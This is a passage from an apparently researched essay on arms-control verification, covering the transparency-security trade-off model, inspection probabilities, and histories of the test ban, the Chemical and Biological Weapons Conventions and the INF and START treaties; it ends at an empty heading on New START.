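| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Best prospects, with little need for intrusive inspection. Example: long-range missiles from 1970 | Agreements possible if states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections. Example: warships |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Agreements possible with intrusive inspections. Example: nuclear technology | A "dead zone" in which inspection is both necessary and too revealing. Example: anti-satellite weapons from the 1970s |

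To test this, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies with which modern states have armed themselves, and checked the list for omissions against arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010. Some technologies changed over time and count more than once, which makes 29 cases. They rated each case high or low on both variables, then looked at whether states had reached agreements, what monitoring the agreements contained, and what negotiators had said about the obstacles.

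Limits on long-range missiles became easier to agree on once the United States could tell Soviet military missiles from space rockets. In 1964 the two countries discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, military missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets still left from large, well-known launch pads. American intelligence could tell them apart, so the United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

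Limits on space weapons became harder to verify as the technology developed. Early satellites did few things, and American intelligence could identify their purposes well enough for the 1967 Outer Space Treaty to do without inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans called it a civilian craft but struggled to find a way to prove it. Satellites had also become important to ordinary military operations, so letting an enemy examine them was dangerous. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

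Bad relations between the superpowers alone do not explain these failures. In June 1979, the same governments signed an agreement limiting long-range missiles while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were getting nowhere. In 1987, they accepted very intrusive inspections for intermediate-range missiles, but the last round of talks on anti-satellite weapons still failed. This comparison between the missile and anti-satellite talks is the best evidence in the study.

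The evidence for the dead zone as a whole is weaker. The zone contains only five cases: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and modern space technology. States did agree to a treaty on biotechnology, though one without verification. Vaynman and Volpe also made the ratings themselves, and causes other than technology may explain why nobody has limited a particular weapon. They accept that the balance of power and domestic politics matter too, and claim only that technology has an effect of its own.

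Vaynman and Volpe's classification of drones conflicts with Altmann's table, which lists a ban on armed uncrewed vehicles as verifiable. Altmann reasoned in 2005 that an inspector standing a few metres away could see a weapon or the mounting for one. Vaynman and Volpe consider a later period, when cheap civilian drones look like military ones and armies use them for many tasks. Altmann saw part of the problem, noting that a robot's gripping arm might later be exchanged for a gun. His conclusion still seems reasonable for large military aircraft, but Vaynman and Volpe have the better case on small commercial drones that a soldier can arm in a workshop.

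They expect military artificial intelligence to fall into the dead zone as well, because inspectors would have to see its software to know its purpose, and states will not want to show it. Inspectors might monitor the chips instead. For such technologies, they suggest rules on what states do rather than what they own. An attack is easier to observe than a capability, but others can respond only after the damage is done.

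### The odds of finding one site

Even inspectors who recognise every breach they see can miss one by visiting the wrong sites, and this becomes more likely as more sites are able to do the forbidden work. Suppose that exactly one site is breaking a ban and that such inspectors visit ten sites a year, chosen at random. If only 50 factories could do the work, the inspectors would have a 20 per cent chance (10/50) of finding the breach in a given year. If 50,000 small laboratories could do it, the chance would fall to 0.02 per cent (10/50,000), and inspectors would have to visit 10,000 laboratories a year to bring it back to 20 per cent.

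If inspectors make a fresh random choice of factories each year, their chance of catching the violator within ten years is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. For the laboratories, it is still only about 0.2 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the scale is realistic for biology, in which some 17,000 institutions worldwide published papers in 2022. The United States is among the governments that doubt the value of routine inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because there are so many places to inspect.

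Inspectors can use intelligence to narrow their search, however. Suppose intelligence agencies study satellite images, purchases and the accounts of former employees, and list 100 suspicious laboratories. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the laboratory breaking the rules is on the list, visiting ten of the 100 at random has a 0.6 × 10/100, or 6 per cent, chance of finding it. That is 300 times the chance without the list. If the agencies can shorten the list to 20 laboratories without making it less reliable, the chance rises to 30 per cent. A tip from a technician about her own employer may be more useful than any list. If such tips are right half the time, visiting the laboratory she names has a 50 per cent chance of success.

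Inspectors may visit the right laboratory and still accept biodefence as an innocent explanation, which lowers these figures. If they recognise a breach only one time in four, the chance of detection falls from 30 per cent to 7.5 per cent. Even if they knew the address for certain, it could not exceed 25 per cent.

Inspection on suspicion therefore needs far fewer visits than "any-time, any-site" might suggest. Inspectors still need the right to enter almost any site, because a cheat would move the work into whatever kind of building was exempt, and a military laboratory would be an obvious choice. At least 99 of the 100 laboratories on the list are innocent, however, and some of them will have lawful military secrets to protect.

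## Why do armed forces refuse inspection?

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the main obstacle to arms control is the conflict between proving compliance and keeping military secrets, which they call the transparency-security trade-off. Armed forces also have other motives for keeping inspectors out, some of which have little to do with national security.

### The reasons armed forces give

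Inspectors may find targets for an enemy to attack. In a top-secret 1963 paper, which Coe and Vaynman cite in the online appendix to their study, American analysts concluded that the Soviet Union kept rejecting inspection mainly because it feared that foreigners with access to its territory might learn where its weapons were. That knowledge would help the United States destroy them in a first strike.

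Inspection can also give away a planned surprise attack or leave a country more vulnerable to one. A missile on a mobile launcher survives an attack only if the enemy does not know where it is. START I, the 1991 American-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, therefore let either side suspend almost the whole verification system while it dispersed its forces in a crisis (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). The two governments agreed to do this only rarely, but they refused to limit how often or for how long. Inspections could therefore stop during a crisis, when each side most wanted to know what the other was doing.

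A third worry is that inspectors will see programmes the treaty does not cover. In 1984, the US Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted a draft treaty on chemical weapons to give inspectors unimpeded access to all military and government-owned facilities. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the State Department and the intelligence agencies objected that the Soviet Union could then enter secret American sites unrelated to chemical weapons just by lodging a complaint. They added that the United States should not propose what it could not accept itself.

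Some complaints are about money and disruption. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, recalled that the military services objected to the cost of eliminating weapons and to "operational interruptions that were happening because of inspections". The negotiators responded by merging the many types of inspection under START I into two more extensive ones. Complaints of this kind are the easiest to meet, because a treaty can limit the number of visits. The American-Soviet and American-Russian treaties that provided for inspections set annual quotas of 10 to 28 visits.

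A state that wants to stay ahead in military technology has a reason to refuse limits as well as inspectors. Altmann quotes a 2012 guide in which the Pentagon asked for technologies offering "a decisive military superiority to defeat any adversary on any battlefield". In 2015 the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset Strategy". The first two offset strategies responded to Soviet superiority in conventional forces in Europe, while the third was based on the argument that Russia and China were catching up in technology. The first Trump administration dropped the name but still called for "decisive and sustained U.S. military advantages" in its strategy documents.

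Inspectors in a weapons laboratory could shorten such a lead by showing a rival what works. Altmann replies that the lead is temporary anyway, because rivals catch up after a few years, and that everybody is then less secure. Coe and Vaynman doubt that a belief in superiority can by itself explain the lack of agreements, since a government that wants to be superior should still want to spend as little as possible to achieve it. But an agreement that preserved one side's superiority would require its rival to accept second place. When the United States proposed freezing both countries' missile forces in 1964, one Soviet objection was that a freeze would leave the Soviet Union behind.

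### A model of the choice to open or stay closed

Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of cheating cannot fully explain why states refuse arms control, because a state can remove that fear by letting the other side inspect it. They model when a state would choose to do so.

There are two states. State A worries that state B will arm, and B can let A monitor it or refuse. The two also have a dispute, for example over territory, and in each period they have one unit of value to divide. A period runs as follows:

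1. A either takes a costly action against B, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, or offers B a share of what they dispute. The costly action ends the bargaining.
2. B opens itself to monitoring or stays closed, then accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection also leads to costly conflict.
3. If B has accepted, it decides whether to invest secretly in new weapons.
4. If the investment succeeds, B reveals its new strength and demands a larger share. If it has not succeeded yet, A may detect the attempt, and openness makes this more likely.

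Without a deal, B arms and stays closed to inspection. A expects B to arm, so B gains nothing by hiding that. B stays closed because A would also learn other things that could help it in a conflict.

In a deal, A offers B a larger share for as long as B does not arm. If A catches B cheating, the offer ends. The first possibility is a deal without inspection, in which A relies on its own satellites and spies. Coe and Vaynman prove that such a deal is possible if and only if:

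δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | How much a state values a gain in the next period compared with the same gain now; less than 1 |
| λ | The probability that B's investment in arming succeeds within one period |
| τ | The probability that A detects an investment that has not yet succeeded |
| S | The surplus from the deal: everything the two states have to divide, now and later, minus what each would get if the deal ended |
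| k | What one period of investment costs B |
| W | What B can expect to get once it has the new weapons |
| V | What B can expect to get if A catches it and the deal ends |

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, meaning the expected gain from new weapons minus the cost of trying to get them. The left-hand side is what B risks losing. The surplus S is the most A can offer as a reward, and the term in brackets is the probability that the cheating becomes known, either because it succeeds or because A detects it first.

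With the invented values δ = 0.95, λ = 0.2, k = 0.05, S = 1, W = 12 and V = 8, everything the two states could ever divide is worth 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20. If the deal ended, B would get 8, A would get 11, and conflict would destroy the remaining 1. The temptation is −0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 × (12 − 8), or 0.71. The expected loss is 0.95 × (0.2 + 0.8τ), or 0.19 + 0.76τ. B will keep the deal only if τ, the probability that A detects secret arming in each period, is at least 0.52/0.76, or about 0.68. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

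A needs a higher detection rate as the prize for cheating grows. A would need to detect 56 per cent of cheating if W were 11.5, and 93 per cent if W were 13. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear warheads needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden warheads matter less when both sides know that the state has a hundred.

### Why opening up may fail too

Suppose A's satellites would detect secret arming only half the time. B could make detection more likely by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors may learn things that would help A in a war or an arms race. The deal must therefore meet a second condition, the security requirement, which is that openness must not help A so much that A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. B can also expel the inspectors and start arming openly. If the two states' alternatives to the deal are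 together worth more than the deal, no way of dividing its value will keep both states in it.

With the values above, a deal becomes impossible if A's expected result from conflict rises from 11 to more than about 11.25. Limited inspections might catch 75 per cent of attempts and change the expected results of conflict to 11.1 for A and 7.9 for B. The required detection rate would then rise slightly, to 71 per cent, because A would insist on a larger share, leaving less to reward B. Both requirements would still hold, so a deal would be possible.

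Now suppose inspectors can go anywhere and catch every attempt to cheat, but learn so much about B's bases that the results of conflict become 12 for A and 7 for B. No deal is possible, because B would have to concede so much to keep A from using its new knowledge that it would do better to expel the inspectors and arm. More access has made agreement harder, even though B was willing to comply. A government can therefore have a military reason to keep inspectors out even when it has no forbidden weapons, although American officials took Iraq's obstruction before the 2003 war as evidence that it had some.

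The severity of the trade-off depends on the weapon and the country. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning existing material into bombs. Checking the first requires visits to a few large plants, but checking the second might require visits to many military bases, because the work is small-scale, quick and easy to disguise as ordinary explosives testing. A country with a free press and civilian-owned plants also has less to lose from inspections than one whose army runs the plants and whose government conceals most of its affairs.

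Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspection revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This depends on their assumption that each period is short, so B can gain little before A reacts. In the worked example, if W were 14, even certain detection would not deter B from cheating, since B would risk losing 0.95 for an expected gain of 1.09. The result is therefore more convincing for battleships, which take years to build, than for a weapon that a state could complete before anyone could respond.

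The model also assumes that A never raises a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain, because B might be punished even if it complied. Biodefence laboratories are a likely source of such alarms.

The underlying problem is that A cannot credibly promise to ignore what its inspectors learn. In principle, a neutral inspectorate that reported only whether B was complying would solve this. But B might fear that the inspectorate was biased or that A's spies had joined it, as American spies reportedly joined the United Nations inspectors in Iraq. A world authority would face the same suspicion as long as its member states kept armies that could use what its inspectors found.

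### Britain's empty cupboard

Between the two world wars, the great powers negotiated over several kinds of weapons but succeeded mainly with large warships. The Washington and London naval treaties limited the ships' size, total tonnage and guns without inspectors. A battleship took years to build in an open yard, where a spy or a journalist could see it. The British Admiralty considered inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or checking the size of their guns. Small breaches of the tonnage limits might escape notice, but the Admiralty thought they would matter little.

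Aircraft and armies were harder to limit. A factory could switch from airliners to bombers, and a country with conscription could quickly expand its army by calling up trained civilians. The powers knew that inspection could work, because Allied inspectors had supervised Germany's disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles. Even the French, who distrusted Germany most, admitted that the inspections had been effective and insisted on similar ones in any wider agreement.

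Britain's internal papers show why it refused inspection. In 1932 the Admiralty warned the cabinet that inspectors might discover how far its stocks of war material had shrunk. Some had reached a "dangerously low level", which was acceptable only because other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had also promised, under the Treaty of Locarno, to help France against a German attack, and its leaders worried that France might stop believing the promise if it saw how low the stocks were. The United States feared that inspections would show Japan too much about American defences in the Philippines.

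This is strong evidence for the trade-off, because ministers and admirals gave these reasons to one another in private, where they had no need to impress foreign governments. Coe and Vaynman found little support in the records for another explanation, that the powers limited offensive weapons and kept defensive ones. Each government tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

Coe and Vaynman note that a complete ban on motor vehicles, civilian as well as military, might have made limits on mechanised armies easy to check from outside. No country would have accepted such a ban. Countries can avoid inspections of a dual-use technology by agreeing to give up its civilian benefits, but this becomes less realistic the more useful the technology is.

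### What the superpowers could check from outside

The same problem appeared early in the Cold War. In 1951 the Central Intelligence Agency examined the effects of the United States and the Soviet Union counting and inspecting each other's forces. It concluded that more thorough inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but would also give away more American secrets. In weighing who would gain more, the analysts expected the Soviets to learn a great deal about atomic research, and the Americans to learn more about general conditions in a closed country. They recommended keeping technical details out of the inspectors' reach. In 1959 the Soviet government described a similar problem at the United Nations and proposed that inspection become more intrusive as disarmament progressed.

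Most of the agreements that followed covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. American officials privately disliked the inspections they were demanding for the failed missile freeze of 1964, because Soviet inspectors might learn about American warheads. By the time of the first strategic arms agreement, SALT I, in 1972, satellites could count missile silos. The negotiators therefore limited launchers, which satellites could see, but not the missiles themselves.

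The comparison has weaknesses. The Soviet Union was behind in numbers in 1964, which was reason enough to reject a freeze. Better satellites and the more recognisable missiles that Vaynman and Volpe emphasise probably both helped, but we cannot tell from this case how much each contributed.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows that a government's position on inspection can change. The treaty banned missiles carried on mobile launchers, which could move at night and avoid detection by satellites. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, and the Soviet Union refused. As an agreement came closer, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in the United States, where they might study stealth aircraft and radar. Critics called the American plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have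 let inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended having no inspections at all.

In the end both sides accepted inspections, including permanent monitoring at the gates of one missile factory each. The Soviet factory made a banned missile and a permitted one with nearly identical first stages. American engineers designed a scanner that could tell them apart by the size of the second stage, without opening the canister. Inspectors would miss some violations, but both governments now thought the remaining risk was small enough and their secrets safe enough.

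Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied, including the one between Iraq and the United States, account for almost 40 per cent of world military spending in the past two centuries. How much of that spending the trade-off caused is unknown. Their cases are good evidence that the trade-off is common and sometimes decisive. But they chose a few important negotiations and did not count every attempt at arms control, so the cases cannot establish that the trade-off is the main reason most arms remain unlimited.

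### Politics at home

According to Coe and Vaynman, other works, including Nancy Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* (1999), recognise the fear of spying but regard domestic politics as the most critical obstacle. No verification system detects every violation, so a government has to decide what is "adequate", and its factions may disagree. When the US Senate debated the SALT II treaty, senators argued mainly about whether the government could detect Soviet cheating.

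In the worked example, such a quarrel can arise even when everybody accepts the same formula. An official who values B's position after successful cheating at 12 will call 70 per cent detection adequate, but a colleague who values it at 13 will reject the same treaty because 93 per cent is needed. Neither can prove the other wrong, because they disagree about what would happen in a future conflict.

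Coe and Vaynman reply that the trade-off makes these quarrels hard to settle. If inspection carried no risk, the two governments could adopt whatever level of monitoring the most suspicious faction demanded. This is a good answer for a faction that sincerely fears cheating, but not for one that opposes any treaty and uses verification as an acceptable way to say so, because such a faction can always raise its demands. The United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have considered safe to accept itself, confident that the Soviets would refuse and leave it with the "moral high ground".

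Governments may also not want an agreement enough to get as far as discussing inspection. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that leaders in Washington, Moscow and Beijing do not think failure would do much harm. Nothing has frightened them as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened their predecessors. Each also fears that appearing eager would invite the others to demand concessions on other issues. A Russian official who wanted nuclear talks, for example, would have to overcome colleagues who preferred to save the talks as a bargaining chip over Ukraine. Better inspection methods would not remove these obstacles.

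In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that domestic uncertainty, caused by a change of leader or social unrest, can also make arms control possible. Rivals that previously relied on informal understandings may protect themselves with a lightly monitored agreement, while those that expected each other to cheat may take a calculated risk on one with intensive verification. The Soviet change of position under Mikhail Gorbachev looks like an example of the second case. The argument adds a reason, missing from the 2019 model, why two states with the same weapons and secrets might agree in one year after failing in another.

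### Telling a real cost from a pretext

An army that fears for its secrets and an army that fears embarrassment will both say that inspection endangers national security. One way to tell them apart is to see whether they refuse inspection only where they have secrets to protect. The Soviet Union rejected mandatory inspections on its own territory for decades, saying in the nuclear test-ban talks that they would amount to espionage. But in 1959 it accepted on-site inspection in Antarctica, far from its important military sites. A government that objected to inspection on principle would have refused there too. The American analysts of 1963 nevertheless noticed a second, political motive: the Soviet leadership disliked letting any authority it did not control operate on Soviet soil. No device for protecting military secrets would have overcome that objection.

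Private records are better evidence of motives than public statements, as the British cabinet papers show, but they usually become available decades too late to help negotiators. A more practical test is to offer an inspection method that protects the secret. If a general objects that inspectors would see a permitted missile, and engineers produce a scanner that does not show it, the general should drop the objection. If he raises a new objection each time one is met, secrecy was probably not the real concern. But the test works only if the method is safe, and the army that has to judge its safety may be looking for an excuse to refuse.

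Outsiders can also ask whom inspection would harm. In August 1986 the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's inner circle, discussed inspections of conventional forces in Europe. Sergei Akhromeev, the head of the General Staff, objected that foreigners would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions were, and "see all that shame". The politicians outvoted him. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, later wrote that the resistance was basically "an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". Coe and Vaynman take him to mean weaknesses that threatened the positions of Soviet officials, especially in the military, more than the country's safety.

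Embarrassment and military weakness are harder to separate than that reading suggests. A badly organised division embarrasses its commander and is also easier to defeat, just as Britain's empty stores were both a scandal and a military weakness. This is a problem for Coe and Vaynman's theory, which can explain any outcome if a refusal is taken to show that the trade-off was severe and an acceptance that it was mild. They avoid the problem where they have independent evidence of what officials believed, as they do for Britain. Their evidence for the Soviet Union is thinner, and much of it comes from memoirs.

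The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has handled confidential information since 1970. Baker quotes its statement that no government has complained of an unauthorised disclosure and that no case has been substantiated. The agency is judging its own record, and most of the plants it visits are civilian. Even so, a military that predicts serious leaks from a similar system should be able to explain what would be different at its own sites.

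Such explanations should be judged by someone who understands the secrets and does not depend on the service that wants to keep them. In Moscow, several government agencies re-examined the risks of missile inspections and concluded that the earlier fears had been exaggerated. Akhromeev had considered only what the Americans would see, but in the 1986 discussion Oleg Grinevsky, one of Gorbachev's advisers, pointed out that inspections in Europe would also let Soviet officers examine American forces.

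## What became of strong inspection rights when states negotiated them?

Governments have negotiated over inspections of suspected nuclear tests, missile bases, chemical plants and biological laboratories. In all four negotiations somebody proposed strong inspection rights, but inspectors ended up with less than the boldest proposal would have given them. The Soviet government refused to let foreigners examine the sites of more than two or three tremors a year that might have been nuclear tests. A quarter of a century later, Soviet generals let American inspectors onto their missile bases.

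### The test ban that left out underground tests

A nuclear test in the atmosphere scatters radioactive particles beyond the tester's borders, where other countries can collect them. An underground test mainly shakes the ground, and in the early 1960s seismologists could not always tell the tremor from an earthquake. A cheating country could also muffle the explosion by setting it off in a very large cavity. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that this could work, but how well depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. A ban on all tests therefore needed inspectors who could visit the source of a suspicious tremor.

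President Dwight Eisenhower endorsed a test ban in 1957, provided it included international inspections and a halt to producing material for bombs. Moscow suspected that the inspectors would spy for the West, according to the US-based Arms Control Association. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated in Geneva.

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about both the number of inspections and who would control them. According to the encyclopedia article *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet Union wanted a veto over every operation, while the Americans wanted inspections to be automatic. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, also refused to let a single administrator run the worldwide detection network and demanded a committee of three. He said the American plan would subject Soviet defence "to the will of a third party",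 according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an overview of the Kennedy administration's disarmament papers.

The Soviet offer went up and down. Khrushchev often said that three inspection visits a year would be enough and that more would amount to spying. In late 1961, after the Soviet Union had resumed testing, his negotiators refused any inspection until general disarmament was complete. Two months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, he again offered two or three visits a year.

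| Period | Visits a year the United States wanted | Visits a year the Soviet Union would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Before late 1962 | 12 to 20 | 3, later none |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 3 |

An informal conversation without an interpreter made the gap harder to close. Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had talked with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, and the Soviets came away believing that the United States would accept two to four visits. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, of which only two had to be in areas without earthquakes. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* shows that in April 1963 the department was still telling the ambassador in Moscow how to deny that Dean had offered the lower figure.

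Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, tried to separate inspection from espionage. The Soviet Union could take any reasonable security precaution while bringing inspectors to a site, as long as the inspectors could confirm they were in the right place and work freely within a small area. He admitted that a suspicious tremor might start near a secret defence installation, but thought the two governments could work that out too. Khrushchev replied in January 1963 that inspection was generally unnecessary and that he was offering two or three visits only for the sake of agreement. He treated the visits as a political concession, so American offers to make them safer did not persuade him to allow more.

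Both governments also considered automatic seismic stations, known as "black boxes", which might have replaced some visits. Khrushchev suggested three locations in the Soviet Union. Kennedy objected that all three were outside the regions with the most earthquakes, so the stations would help detect tremors but be of little use in explaining them. He asked for several around Kamchatka and Tashkent, and Khrushchev agreed to move two of his sites. Kennedy's science adviser still thought visits were necessary because little was known about Soviet earthquakes.

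An example with invented numbers shows how much difference four extra visits would have made. Suppose instruments leave 50 tremors a year unexplained and inspectors choose among them at random. If one of the 50 is a secret test, inspectors have a 6 per cent chance of reaching it with three visits and a 14 per cent chance with seven. If five are secret tests, the chance of reaching at least one is 28 per cent with three visits and 55 per cent with seven. So a government that feared a long series of secret tests had a reason to hold out for seven, but neither number offered much protection against a single test. In Daley's account, three and seven were political judgements about how much doubt each government should accept.

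In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even the offer of two or three visits. Ten days after the final round of talks began, the negotiators initialled a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water and required no inspectors. States could keep testing underground as long as the radioactive debris stayed within their borders, as Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* explains. In August the American Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission began preparing more powerful underground tests.

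Besides inspection, a test ban faced opposition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had argued that refraining from tests put American security at risk. In 1962 Kennedy considered supporting a British plan with fewer inspections, partly because he expected the Soviet Union to reject it and take the blame. When powerful people on both sides want to keep testing, a dispute over inspectors can give them a convenient reason not to agree.

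Verification of underground tests improved later. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and trying out methods that went into the 1996 treaty against all nuclear tests. That treaty would let inspectors search the area of a suspicious event, but it has not entered into force.

### Challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The first American proposal on chemical weapons went much further than seven visits. The Joint Chiefs had opposed unimpeded access to government sites but were overruled. In April 1984 Vice President George Bush presented a draft in Geneva that would have required states to open any military or government-owned site within 24 hours of a request. The Soviet Union called this lopsided because the Soviet state owned all its factories, while most American chemical plants were private and would have come under weaker rules.

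In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Shevardnadze, announced that his country would accept inspections on request, with no right of refusal. American officials then had to consider the prospect of foreign inspectors at their own secret sites. Britain practised such inspections at its military bases to learn how much a host could hide without making the visit useless. In July 1991 the United States, together with Britain, Australia and Japan, proposed a weaker form of inspection, in which the host could negotiate over the boundary of the site and what inspectors saw inside it.

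The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 kept the right to inspect anywhere. Under Article IX, any member that suspects a violation may request a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, and the host may not refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its 41 members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the scope of the convention. The suspected state has no vote, so it needs 31 other governments to vote to stop the inspection. In the test-ban talks, the Soviet Union had wanted to be able to stop an inspection by itself.

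The concessions to the host are in the timetable:

1. The host learns of the inspection at least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country.
2. Within 36 hours of the team's arrival, the host brings it to the edge of the site, where inspectors can monitor vehicles that leave.
3. The host may propose a different boundary and negotiate over access, but must let the team inside within 108 hours of its arrival.
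4. The team may then inspect for up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees.

Inside the site, the host can use managed access, shielding secrets unrelated to the convention while still answering the inspectors' question. It may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals covered by the convention, or let inspectors see only a few rooms, which they choose at random. If it hides something, it must make every reasonable effort to prove in another way that it is complying. An air base might keep an aircraft covered but let inspectors sample the floor beneath it.

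The United States later gave itself more protection than the convention allows. Its 1998 implementing law lets the president refuse an inspection that could threaten national security, and bars samples from leaving the country for analysis. No foreign government has had to confront the refusal clause, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. After the former spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in Salisbury in 2018, Britain accused Russia of keeping a stock of nerve agent but did not request a challenge inspection.

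Governments have reasons to hesitate before requesting a challenge inspection. An accuser has to reveal some of its intelligence, and the accused state may be able to empty a small laboratory in the four and a half days before it must let inspectors in. If the inspectors then find nothing, the state can say that they have cleared it. Because nobody has used the right, we don't know whether the possibility of a challenge deters cheating or whether states have stopped believing in the procedure. We also don't know whether a major military power would open a secret base on request.

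Routine inspections have a better record. By July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all the chemical weapons members had declared. This does not rule out undeclared weapons, and Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that Syria's violations did not lead to widespread violations by other states.

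### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no verification system. According to Altmann, its negotiators considered one unnecessary because an army that spread disease would risk infecting its own soldiers and population. Confidence in that reasoning did not last, and government experts studied possible verification measures in 1992 and 1993. From 1995, negotiators drafted a protocol that would add inspections. In March 2001 their chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, presented a compromise text to settle the many passages still in dispute.

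His text allowed modest access compared with the American chemical weapons draft of 1984. Members would declare biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and some other facilities. Inspectors would visit randomly chosen declared sites after giving notice, and the host would decide how much they saw. A member that suspected a violation could request an investigation.

In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol and said that further drafting could not fix it. He argued that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and company secrets at risk. A biodefence laboratory's records could show an enemy which diseases the country cannot yet detect or treat. A drug company might lose a valuable strain of microbe or a production method.

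The two American complaints, that inspectors would see too little and that they would see too much, can both be true of the same visit, because inspectors in a biological laboratory may learn a great deal about its work and still not know its purpose. But the visits in Tóth's text left the host in control of access, so they endangered secrets less than a challenge inspection would have. The European Union, which has a large drug industry of its own, was willing to work from the text. The press reports of secret American biodefence projects six weeks later showed that Washington had real secrets to protect, but the projects were exactly the kind of work that other governments would have wanted to ask about.

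Other governments had objections too. Iran and several other countries wanted members to stop restricting exports of biological equipment to one another. Western governments co-ordinate such restrictions through the Australia Group and would not give them up. Governments also disagreed about whether an investigation should need the approval of the organisation's council or should go ahead unless the council stopped it. Daley lists export controls, biodefence and commercial secrecy among the reasons for the failure. Some states that disliked the text may have been glad to let the United States reject it for them.

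In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the convention's review conference broke off for a year. Members did not seriously return to verification until they set up their working group in December 2022. The group decides by consensus, and by the end of 2024 it had not agreed on any verification measure. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. The announcement alone does not settle who would give the system data, or whether biodefence laboratories would have to.

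### How inspectors reached the missile bases

Perkovich recounts in *No Losers* that Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, persuaded President Ronald Reagan in November 1981 to propose eliminating all intermediate-range missiles. The administration did not expect the proposal to succeed, but it needed to appear interested in arms control so that Congress would pay for new weapons. Six years later, Gorbachev's government surprised Washington by agreeing.

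The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 let American and Soviet inspectors visit a list of agreed sites rather than go anywhere. They named the site only after landing in the country, and the host then had nine hours to take them there. That left little time to hide a missile, but because the sites were listed in advance, the host had years to decide how to protect anything else there. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Because the treaty banned the whole class of missile, a former missile base had fewer secrets left to protect, and inspectors mainly had to confirm that the missiles had not come back.

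START I, signed in 1991, was harder on the military because it left thousands of long-range weapons in service. Inspectors had to visit active bases and count the warheads on missiles that might be used in a war. The host could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them but not see their exact shape. Managed access would later permit the same kind of shielding at chemical sites.

Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about secrecy. Egel and Vaynman write that in the early Cold War, Soviet leaders feared both an American attack and that Soviet citizens might begin to doubt the system's authority if Western audiences learned too much. In the mid-1980s they reassessed how much secrecy they needed, which helped them accept intrusive inspection. Better instruments also helped. When the United States and the Soviet Union measured nuclear tests in joint experiments, they reached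 new conclusions about what their equipment could detect.

Perkovich observes that a treaty needs the support of military leaders to succeed in American politics, and that winning that support usually requires funding weapons the treaty does not limit. In 1972 Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force, complained that the government was using arms talks to "sandbag the Congress into heavy additional arms expenditures". Militaries accepted limits partly because they were compensated. A world authority that intended to abolish national forces could not offer them future weapons programmes.

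States could agree to strong inspection rights without good relations. Egel and Vaynman note that Washington and Moscow negotiated the INF Treaty during a tense period, when the United States was accusing the Soviet Union of breaking earlier agreements. The Soviet violations included building a forbidden radar station at Krasnoyarsk and encrypting missile-test data that should have been shared. Neither led the two governments to give up on new treaties. Each side needed to believe that the other would gain from the agreement, which did not require much trust.

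### How New START inspections stopped

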